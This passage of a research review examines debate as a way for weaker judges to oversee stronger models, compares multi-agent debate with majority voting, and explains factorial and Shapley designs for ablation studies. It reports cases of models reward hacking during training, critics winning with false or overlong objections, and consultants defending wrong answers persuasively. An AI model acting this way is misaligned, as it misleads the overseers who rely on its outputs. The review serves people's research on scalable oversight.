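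These conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. A random ranking would put the three successful pairings on top one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered several possible predictors, which makes a chance match more likely. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, which could explain their success. The researchers call the rule a hypothesis and suggest that developers measure the gap between critic and judge on a small labeled sample before relying on debate.

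In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic may be untrustworthy, but this experiment did not test the judge against an untrustworthy critic. The instructions for the code tasks described a collaborative review in which proposer and critic could both win, so the critic had nothing to gain from misleading the judge.

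### How the judge's strength changes the gain

Elasky and colleagues then took the larger Qwen pairing and changed only the judge. They replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model and, separately, simplified the judge's instructions, which had originally told it to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through an example itself.

| Gain of debate over consultancy, in points | 35B judge | 122B judge |
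|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Simpler instructions | 7.3 | 1.9 |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Debate hardly changed, with a macro-F1 between 83.3% and 84.7% in all four cases. The gain shrank because consultancy improved, from 69.2% to as much as 82.0%. With the original instructions, the 35B judge overruled correct solutions too often when no critic was present, which made debate look better by comparison. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so the gains there could also depend on the wording. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format.

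A stronger judge and simpler instructions each closed part of the same gap. This is a negative interaction, like the one between A and B in the invented example. The result also fits the first condition, since a critic helps a judge less if the judge can already classify solutions well.

### Should the baseline include forced lies?

Several of these comparisons make consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge sides with the consultant with probability c when the consultant is right and w when it is wrong. If the consultant is right in a share k of cases, the judge's accuracy is

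k·c + (1 − k)(1 − w)

In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so k is 0.5. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so k is the model's own accuracy, which for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 84% on the text tasks with no hidden information. A hypothetical judge that accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is correct (c = 0.9) and 70% of the time when it is wrong (w = 0.7) would be 60% accurate under assigned consultancy and about 80% accurate under open consultancy. A debate that led to 75% accuracy would therefore do better than assigned consultancy and worse than open consultancy, although the judge is equally gullible in both.

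Michael and colleagues defend assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound truthful because people can't tell whether it is. Assigning the answer also gives both answers the same prior probability, as in debate. Kenton and colleagues used assigned consultancy too, but warn that it is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. Elasky and colleagues left it out because it can penalize consultancy by making the model defend answers it would never have given. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy, and that the known disadvantage of consultancy comes from experiments that assigned models wrong answers to defend.

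The results change considerably in open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the cases where the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. They did the same for debate, with an opponent defending the other answer. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did worse in debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often in debate.

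Open consultancy estimates how often a judge will be right when the model mostly tries to answer correctly. Assigned consultancy shows how easily a judge falls for a false argument, which matters more if models may deceive. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, probably because they were trained to be honest, so a deceptive model could be more convincing than this baseline suggests. Reporting c and w separately would let readers work out the accuracy for whatever share of wrong answers they expect.

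### Human judges and cooperative experts

Most of these judges were language models, and people may respond differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed people arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, but the judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With assigned consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started 10 points lower, which accounts for about half the difference between the two changes.

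Five commercial models judged the same debates without instructions about what to believe, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them less than it helped people.

Earlier results for AI judges were more favorable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that both human and AI judges assessed factual claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy. The most accurate judges, at 78.5%, were language models given human personas known to the debaters.

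The experts may not need to oppose each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two skilled opponents. For a second pair of models, the judge's strength made no significant difference.

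### What training may add

Nearly all of these figures measure the accuracy of a judge who reads arguments from models that were not trained on its verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, though, and a component that changes no verdicts could still affect what a model learns. A model trained against a rebutting opponent might stop making claims that are easy to refute. Removing the rebuttals at judging time would then make them look useless, despite their effect during training. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about rebuttals to judging time.

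Two of the studies offer indirect evidence, because they selected more persuasive arguments instead of training models to write them. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found only a small benefit from stronger debaters, mainly on tasks where the judge could not see the article.

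Arnesen and colleagues trained their models with a variant of DPO that used the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge was 4 points more accurate with debaters trained this way than with debaters that had only been through SFT. Consultancy training made the consultant more persuasive, raising its win rate from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted 70% fewer and repeated themselves more, although the drop in quotations was barely statistically significant. The debaters' skills carried over better than the consultants' did to a judge they had not trained with. The researchers conclude that having an opponent discourages tricks that work only on one judge. The judge could not see the story, so training may have taught the debaters mainly to supply more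 evidence.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests the effect of adding a critic during training on mathematics problems where the judge sees the whole question. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticize them, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. Without the critic, the model began reward hacking, and its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

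This is better evidence for debate as a training method than any result at judging time. But besides adding a critic, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the model to write solutions on only half of each batch. Slower learning could account for part of the delay in reward hacking. Critiques also had to be kept to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers.

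Rebuttal seemed to help in this setting. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critique made up for it. The null results for rebuttal at judging time may therefore not hold during training, especially with a weak judge.

It is less clear whether the critic should train as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes two other experiments from 2026. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several samples. They found that a critic improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. Wells and colleagues trained both the solver and the critic on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. A direct test would train the same solver against a frozen critic and against one that keeps learning, with the same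 learning rate and number of solutions in both runs.

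## Debate among several models: discussion or majority voting

In multi-agent debate, which has no judge to persuade, several models work on the same question and try to catch each other's factual errors and mistakes in reasoning. The method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) and works as follows:

1. Each model, or agent, answers the question on its own.
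2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers, including the reasoning, and revises its own.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

The agents are usually copies of one model, and their answers differ only because the model samples its words at random.

When a group of debating models does better than a single model, the improvement may come from the discussion, or from voting over several answers instead of relying on one. To measure what the discussion adds, we have to compare the full method with a vote over answers produced without discussion.

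### Why voting helps without discussion

Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 70% of the time, and we collect five independent answers. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which has the probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.837

Voting alone therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, although no agent has read another's answer.

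Majority voting only works if the right answer is the model's most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting over five answers lowers its accuracy to 32%. If its mistakes are instead spread evenly over three wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, and voting over five answers raises accuracy to about 51%, with ties broken at random.

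The answers also have to be reasonably independent, and copies of one model tend to share misconceptions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for averaging N estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ. The average is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to only 1.7. Votes don't behave exactly like averages, but they lose value in much the same way when the agents make the same errors.

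### Comparisons with the same number of answers

Du and colleagues compared debate with majority voting, but the vote used only three answers, while their debate produced nine from three agents and two rounds of discussion. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on a version of GPT-3.5, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems instead of the 100 that Du and colleagues had used.

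| Answers generated | Debate | Voting only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 76.7% |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The first row is a single answer, so there is nothing to vote on. Debate gained 6.3 points over that answer, while a vote over the first three answers gained 5.8. The half-point difference is well within the margin of error. When voting also used nine answers, it beat debate by 5.2 points, so the discussion was a poor use of the six extra model calls.

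Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction, in which one model reviews its own answer and tries again. Earlier studies that reported large gains had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds of review, which took five model calls instead of one, and GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The earlier gains came from the stopping rule, which kept the models from changing right answers to wrong ones.

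In another case, the gain came from clearer instructions. On a writing task, self-correction had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback instructions explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 with a single call. Adding self-correction to the improved prompt took seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1.

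*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, testing five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Each debate method used about six model calls per question. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which uses one call and asks the model to reason step by step. None of the five methods was significantly better than chain-of-thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, including those on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

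| | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Debate as designed by Du and colleagues | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

On MMLU, debate scores 9.4 points higher than a direct answer but 6.0 points lower than step-by-step reasoning. Many papers on new debate methods used only the direct answer as their baseline, which helps explain their favorable results.

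Zhang and colleagues write that this form of debate did worse than step-by-step reasoning on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. In their table, however, debate scored higher on GSM8K and MATH, and on MATH it also beat majority voting. Another method, AgentVerse, raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 78.1% to 85.6%. Voting is hardly practical for that test because two correct programs rarely have identical text. Debate still did worse overall, with exceptions in mathematics and programming.

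### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the effect of discussion from that of majority voting. They compared three layouts of five agents. In the decentralized layout, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, each agent reads only some of the others' answers, and in the centralized layout, one agent combines the others' answers into a new one. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds. The table gives each layout's best average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

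| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Centralized debate | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Decentralized debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Majority voting scored highest for both models, even though it used only five answers and a two-round debate produces 15. Longer debates usually did worse. The decentralized Qwen debate averaged 70.5% over five rounds, which was below the score for a single answer.

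For Qwen, however, voting's lead comes from one task, a set of 100 arithmetic problems. Voting solved 99% of them and the best debate 76%. Discussion made little difference on the other six tasks, where debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. (A second table in the paper lists a lower formal logic score for the same debate, which would reduce debate's average to 72.9%.) Voting's lead is more robust for Llama, where it beat the best debate on six of the seven tasks and still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic.

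Choi and colleagues found that whether voting or debate scores higher can also depend on how a program extracts the answers. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K with voting and 88.7% with debate. With the looser extraction method that Du and colleagues had used, the scores were 67.0% for voting and 75.3% for debate. The looser method marked many correct answers as wrong, so part of debate's apparent advantage may come from answers being easier to extract after a discussion. Answer format had a similar effect in the comparisons of DPO variants.

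In smaller tests, a 32B Qwen model and GPT-4 did about equally well with debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen 7B agents different professional roles, debate scored higher than voting on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but still lower on GSM8K.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran six of the seven tasks again, with four agents and three random seeds.

| Average accuracy | Single answer | Decentralized debate | Vote |
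|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3% | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 68.9% | 68.5% |

Debate scored higher than voting for two models and lower for the other two. The debate scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the better of two rounds. Voting also appears in a second set of results, for the sparse layout. A vote without discussion has no layout, so the two sets should agree, but the average for the smallest Qwen model is 49.9% in one and 52.4% in the other, and its GSM8K score is 49.4% in one and 60.4% in the other. These differences are an unintended measure of noise. Of the four gaps between debate and voting, only the 7-point lead of voting for Qwen2.5-3B is clearly larger than this noise.

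### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Take an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief afterward is

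0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, if the belief always equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds when identical agents all read each other. On average, the agent therefore learns nothing from the debate, although a particular debate can still move toward the right answer or away from it.

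The vote at the end doesn't make up for this, because discussion also makes the answers more alike. Suppose again that five agents are each right 70% of the time. If the discussion leads all of them to adopt one of the original answers at random, the group is right 70% of the time and the final vote adds nothing. If they all adopt the original majority answer, the group is right 83.7% of the time, the same as if they had voted at the start. To do better, the agents would have to recognize when a minority is right.

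The result depends on the agents being equally knowledgeable and counting answers without judging the arguments. The table shows what happens to the agent in the example when either assumption fails.

| What the agent reads | Expected belief afterward |
|---|---|
| An answer from an equally good peer | 0.60 |
| An answer from a peer who is right 90% of the time | 0.65 |
| An answer from a peer who is right 30% of the time | 0.55 |
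| An answer from an equally good peer, but the agent detects and ignores half of all wrong answers | 0.62 |

Better-informed peers do not necessarily help the group. A peer who is right 90% of the time also reads the weaker agent's answer, which lowers the peer's belief in the right answer. Choi and colleagues show that if all agents read each other and their beliefs rest on equal total counts, the group's combined belief is still a martingale, so debate does not change it on average. For the group to improve, the better-informed agents have to carry more weight. Arguments that can be checked, such as a calculation or a quotation, are a more promising exception, since they give an agent a reason to accept a right answer and reject a wrong one.

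Choi and colleagues call the measured accuracy of individual agents "essentially flat" over five rounds. Qwen's accuracy changed by about a point or less on four tasks, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and by more than 4 points on both GSM8K and arithmetic. An even larger drop seems to have come earlier on arithmetic, where Qwen solved 81.4% of the problems when it answered alone, but its agents averaged only 54.0% after the first round of discussion. A martingale can't account for losses of this size. Discussion appears to have harmed Qwen's performance on tasks that take several steps of reasoning, perhaps because the agents adopted each other's mistakes or because the longer prompts disrupted their calculations.

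### When debate can beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can do better than voting. They studied groups of models that evaluate answers, for example by grading students' work or checking facts. A majority vote can fail on such tasks even when some of the models are right.

In their theory, what an agent says is evidence about an underlying concept, such as the correct way to understand the question. Agents combine this evidence according to the rules of probability, so a strong argument counts for more than a weak one. As an illustration, suppose two agents defend answer A with weak arguments and a third defends B with a strong one. Each weak argument is 1.5 times as likely to appear if A is right as it is if B is right. The strong argument is 10 times as likely to appear if B is right. For a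 reader with no prior opinion, the odds in favor of B are

10 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4.4

which corresponds to a probability of 82%. A vote would have chosen A by two to one.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate the conditions of the proof. Given the underlying concept, an agent's next response must not depend on anything else, including the question and the earlier discussion. At least one agent must start with a response that fits the true concept better than any other. If these and some milder technical conditions hold, the debate is more likely than the initial vote to produce the right answer. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible because Choi's describes agents that have no way to tell a good response from a bad one, while Hu's describes groups in which a good response stands out.

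It is less certain whether real models meet Hu's conditions. Copies of one model often repeat the same misconception, and under the theory each repetition would count as new evidence. The agents must also recognize strong arguments, and Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to judge their own reasoning correctly. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) for the view that models, unlike groups of people, struggle to recognize and disregard poor contributions. Still, an independent critic helped some of the judges in judged debate, so models do sometimes benefit from criticism.

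Choi and colleagues tested how much agents would gain if they never abandoned a right answer. They used the correct answers to lock in each agent's response as soon as it was right. Qwen's average in decentralized debates then rose to more than 82%, well above the 76.9% from voting. This shows that the agents often produced the right answer at some point, but the method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers. When the researchers instead used the group's majority answer, which is available in practice, the best average was 76.3%, slightly below voting.

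Yoa and colleagues instead limit debate to questions where it is likely to help. One model answers first. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty, the system queries other models one at a time. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer. They report accuracy similar to ordinary debate, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

They also prove a minimum for the gain. If the first model is uncertain on a share u of the questions, a consulted model supplies a good response in a share s of those cases, and that response raises the chance of a right answer by d, accuracy rises by at least

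u × s × d

With u = 0.3, s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this is 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting another model does no harm when no good response is available. That is a strong assumption, because models in the self-correction experiments often abandoned correct answers.

### Diverse answers and stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues change debate in two ways. First, they sample more answers than they need and start the debate with a selection of as many different answers as possible. Second, they train the agents with reinforcement learning to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. They report that debate with these changes beats both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks.

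In the example with counts of 3 to 2, confidence would matter if agents were more confident when they were right. If a right answer counted twice and a wrong one once, the expected belief after reading one answer would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. But the training reward depends on the correct answers, so the trained agents have received information that an ordinary vote among untrained models lacks. Measuring what the discussion itself contributes would require having the same trained agents vote without discussion, with each vote weighted by the agent's confidence.

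Diverse starting answers are more likely to include the right one, but selecting for diversity can also remove useful information. Suppose ten sampled answers include seven right ones and three different wrong ones. The most varied selection of five contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. If only one of the ten is right and the rest repeat the same mistake, the most varied selection is sure to include the right answer, whereas a random choice of five would miss it half the time. Selecting for diversity should therefore help mainly on difficult questions. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that debate works better on harder datasets, where the starting answers vary more.

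Another way to get more varied answers is to use different models. Zhang and colleagues had the agents draw a model at random from a pool for each response, and all five debate methods improved. But different models share fewer mistakes, which also makes voting more effective. A gain over debate among identical models therefore can't be credited to better discussion unless the debate is also compared with a vote over the same mixture of models.

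Nguyen and colleagues preserve disagreement during the debate by having a separate model select the responses that differ most from each other and from the majority. The agents read only those responses, along with the previous round's vote and a confidence score for each response. With these additions, debate beat voting by 1.1 to 5.9 points in the decentralized layout, depending on the model.

Their ablations suggest that disagreement accounts for only part of the improvement. In one test, they told the selecting model to keep similar responses instead of different ones.

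| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Selection of similar responses | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| Selection of differing responses | 79.7% | 43.4% |
| Vote without debate | 73.0% | 40.1% |

Selecting similar responses, the opposite of what the method is designed to do, produced about 80% of the gain on both tasks. On arithmetic, it did no better than a vote without any discussion. Most of the improvement over ordinary debate must therefore come from something else, such as the shorter prompts, the confidence scores or the reminder of the previous vote.

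## How to design a study that separates the parts

Many questions in these cases remain open because nobody did the training run that would answer them. Sharma and colleagues could test how much AI feedback contributed because they also trained models on GPT-4's own answers, a step the usual recipe leaves out. Researchers can plan such runs before they train anything, and the steps are much the same for any combined method.

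### List everything that changed

The first step is to list every difference between the method and its baseline. For a fine-tuned language model, the list includes the prompts, the example answers and who wrote them, the labels, the loss, which weights are updated, the number of updates, the prompt format and the software.

Even a simple comparison can vary several things at once. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares a preference method with plain SFT on the responses that the method had selected as desirable. SFT scored 55.0 on IFEval and the preference method scored 57.3. But SFT updated all the model's weights, while the preference method trained only small low-rank adapters. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isolates neither factor. SFT also used about half as many examples.

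Software belongs on the list too. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the training toolkit AlignTune, warn that the acceleration library Unsloth modifies a code library that other training programs share. Two runs with identical settings can then train differently if they load their libraries in a different order. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a result that didn't reproduce because software the experiment relied on had changed, although the difference looked like random variation.

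As with the Olmo 3 checkpoints, comparing a company's published models can't separate the components. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares base models with their chat versions only to show that the effects of alignment vary by model. To find what caused a particular change, it uses its own experiments, which keep the base model, data and test questions fixed and vary SFT and reward optimization separately.

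### State a claim for each part

The next step is to write down what each component is supposed to do, including the outcome, the comparison and the smallest gain that would matter. For example, instead of "preference training matters", which is too vague to test, the claim could be that preference training adds at least 3 points on IFEval to a model that has already been through SFT on the same answers.

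Researchers need to choose the outcome measure in advance because different measures can favor different methods. Verma compared four ways of stabilizing a training run. One ranked first on validation accuracy at step 40 but last on the highest training reward within 100 steps, partly because its run ended early. A researcher who chose the measure afterward could have reported that method as either the best or the worst.

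Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, registered their predictions before using reinforcement learning on a model that reasons in Greek. The training raised the model's rate of obeying an instruction to think in English by 9.1 points. The improvement was real but fell short of the threshold they had set, and they reported it that way.

### Choose the combinations to run

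Suppose a method has three components: better example answers (A), a round of preference training (B) and a new system prompt (C). A researcher measures every combination.

| none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 60 | 51 | 63 | 63 | 61 | 64 |

The full method gains 14 points. To divide up that gain, write v(S) for the score with a set of components S, and N for the full set. Leave-one-out credits component i with

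v(N) − v(N without i)

and adding it alone to the baseline credits it with

v(i alone) − v(none)

For A, these are 64 − 61 = 3 points and 62 − 50 = 12 points. Either design needs only k + 1 configurations for k components.

A full factorial design runs all 2ᵏ combinations. A component's average effect is the mean score of the combinations that include it minus the mean score of those that don't, which for A is 63 − 55.5 = 7.5. The design also measures interactions directly. The interaction between A and B is

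v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 63 − 62 − 60 + 50 = −9

The same calculation with C present also gives −9, so C doesn't affect how much A and B overlap. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of a recommendation system, applies this formula to eight combinations of three components. To limit the number of runs, it tests a fourth component only with the best and most informative of the eight.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. For component i, the average over all orders of joining is

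φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of components in S. With three components, the weight is 1/3 when i joins first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it joins second. For A, this gives

12/3 + 3/6 + 12/6 + 3/3 = 7.5

| Design | Question it answers | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
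| Leave-one-out | What would the full method lose without this part? | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Addition to the baseline | What would this part achieve alone? | 12 | 10 | 1 | 23 |
| Addition in the order A, B, C | What did each step add in this order? | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Full factorial, average effect | What does this part add on average, and does that depend on the others? | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Shapley value | How should the parts share credit for the total gain? | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 14 |

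The last two rows agree because the example has no three-way interaction. If it had one, each component's Shapley value would include a third of it and each average effect would include a quarter, so only the Shapley values would be guaranteed to sum to 14. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to rate models that work in teams, lists four properties that together determine this formula: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

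Those properties make the Shapley value a fair way to share credit but a poor guide to decisions. A adds 12 points if B is absent and 3 if B is present, so nobody who adds or removes A will see a change of 7.5 points, its Shapley value.

In leave-one-out tests, the losses from removing each component often add up to much less than the total gain. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a study of map-making from images, the full model scored 0.093 higher than a bare one, but the losses from removing each of its four components totaled only 0.028. The paper concludes that the components overlap, which is plausible. But the researchers never trained the model with all four components removed, so other differences between the full and bare models could account for some of the gap.

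When a full factorial design needs too many runs, a researcher can run both the add-one and leave-one-out designs, which together take 2k + 2 configurations for k components. If adding a component alone improves results much more than removing it from the full method worsens them, it must overlap with other components. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot system whose developers added components one after another, then ran a leave-one-out test because the gains they first measured could depend on the order. Letting the robot adjust its base position mattered a good deal in both tests, which makes that finding more reliable than if it came from only one.

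Shapley values require testing all 2ᵏ combinations of k parts, so researchers use them mostly where switching a part on or off doesn't require new training. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies them to the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of AI agents. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) approximates them for a model's layers by removing at most four layers at a time, which inflates the values but, according to the paper, keeps the ranking accurate. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that the formula's guarantees can fail when a model's outputs are random. A useless part can then get credit by chance, so each combination's score needs to be averaged over several runs.

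### Run a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced selection of the combinations. In the example, a researcher could run only A, B, C and ABC. Each component is then present in two of the four runs, and the average effects are

A: (62 + 64)/2 − (60 + 51)/2 = 7.5

B: (60 + 64)/2 − (62 + 51)/2 = 5.5

C: (51 + 64)/2 − (62 + 60)/2 = −3.5

The results for A and B are correct, but C appears to lower the score by 3.5 points, although it adds 1 point in every combination. The cause is aliasing, which means that two effects can't be separated using the chosen runs. In these four runs, C's effect is mixed with half the interaction between A and B, which gives 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Repeating the same runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. The other four combinations would give +5.5 points for C, and the average of the two results is the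 correct value of 1.

With more components, researchers can test a fraction of the combinations without mixing any component's effect with a two-way interaction. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) does this for four components of an AI agent, using 8 of the 16 combinations. The two-way interactions are still mixed with one another.

With five components, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to separate the two-way interactions as well. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. Sengupta trained the 16 combinations with one, three or five of the changes switched on, each with two random seeds. Estimates for single changes are mixed only with four-way interactions, and estimates for pairs only with three-way interactions, which researchers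 usually assume to be small. The study concerns pretraining, but the design would work equally well for alignment.

Four of the five changes reduced the model's loss on average. The fifth, a gate on the attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline in a single run. Across the 16 combinations, it increased the loss by 0.002 on average, which is within the margin of error. An add-one-in test would therefore have made the gate look more useful than it was on average. But the average doesn't show whether the best model, which had all five changes, would improve without the gate, because the 16 combinations didn't include the other four changes without it.

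Repeating the runs also mattered. With one run per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects. That estimate was about six times too high, so only three effects stood out. The second set of runs showed that the effects of a fourth change and several interactions were also real.

Factorial designs are efficient because every run helps to measure every component. With eight runs, a leave-one-out study of three components can train each of its four configurations twice, so it estimates each component's effect by comparing two runs with two others. A full factorial compares four runs with four, which halves the variance of each estimate. In a design with two components, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the interaction estimate has four times the variance.

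### Treat the order of training stages as a component

All these formulas assume that a set of components has a single score, regardless of their order. Training stages can violate that assumption, because preference training before SFT may produce a different model from preference training after it. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an example with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own outputs. Reinforcement learning made the student substantially stronger but made later distillation harmful.

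*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) splits a model's total gain into an SFT part, measured from the starting model, and a reinforcement learning part, measured from the SFT checkpoint. The two parts always sum to the total, but they answer only the third question in the table.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) goes further by comparing five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always comes first because it teaches the model the answer format that the later stages and the test require. The researchers usually trained the earlier stages on balanced data that favored neither side, so that they could separate a later stage's effect from what the model had already learned. Testing DPO and GRPO in both orders requires one extra sequence and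 shows whether a stage's contribution depends on its position.

### Replace a component before deleting it

Deleting a component often changes more than intended. If a method has a model criticize its answer before revising it, deleting the critique also shortens the text and reduces compute. A placebo control avoids this by keeping length, format and compute the same. Here, the researcher could replace each critique with one of equal length written for a different answer.

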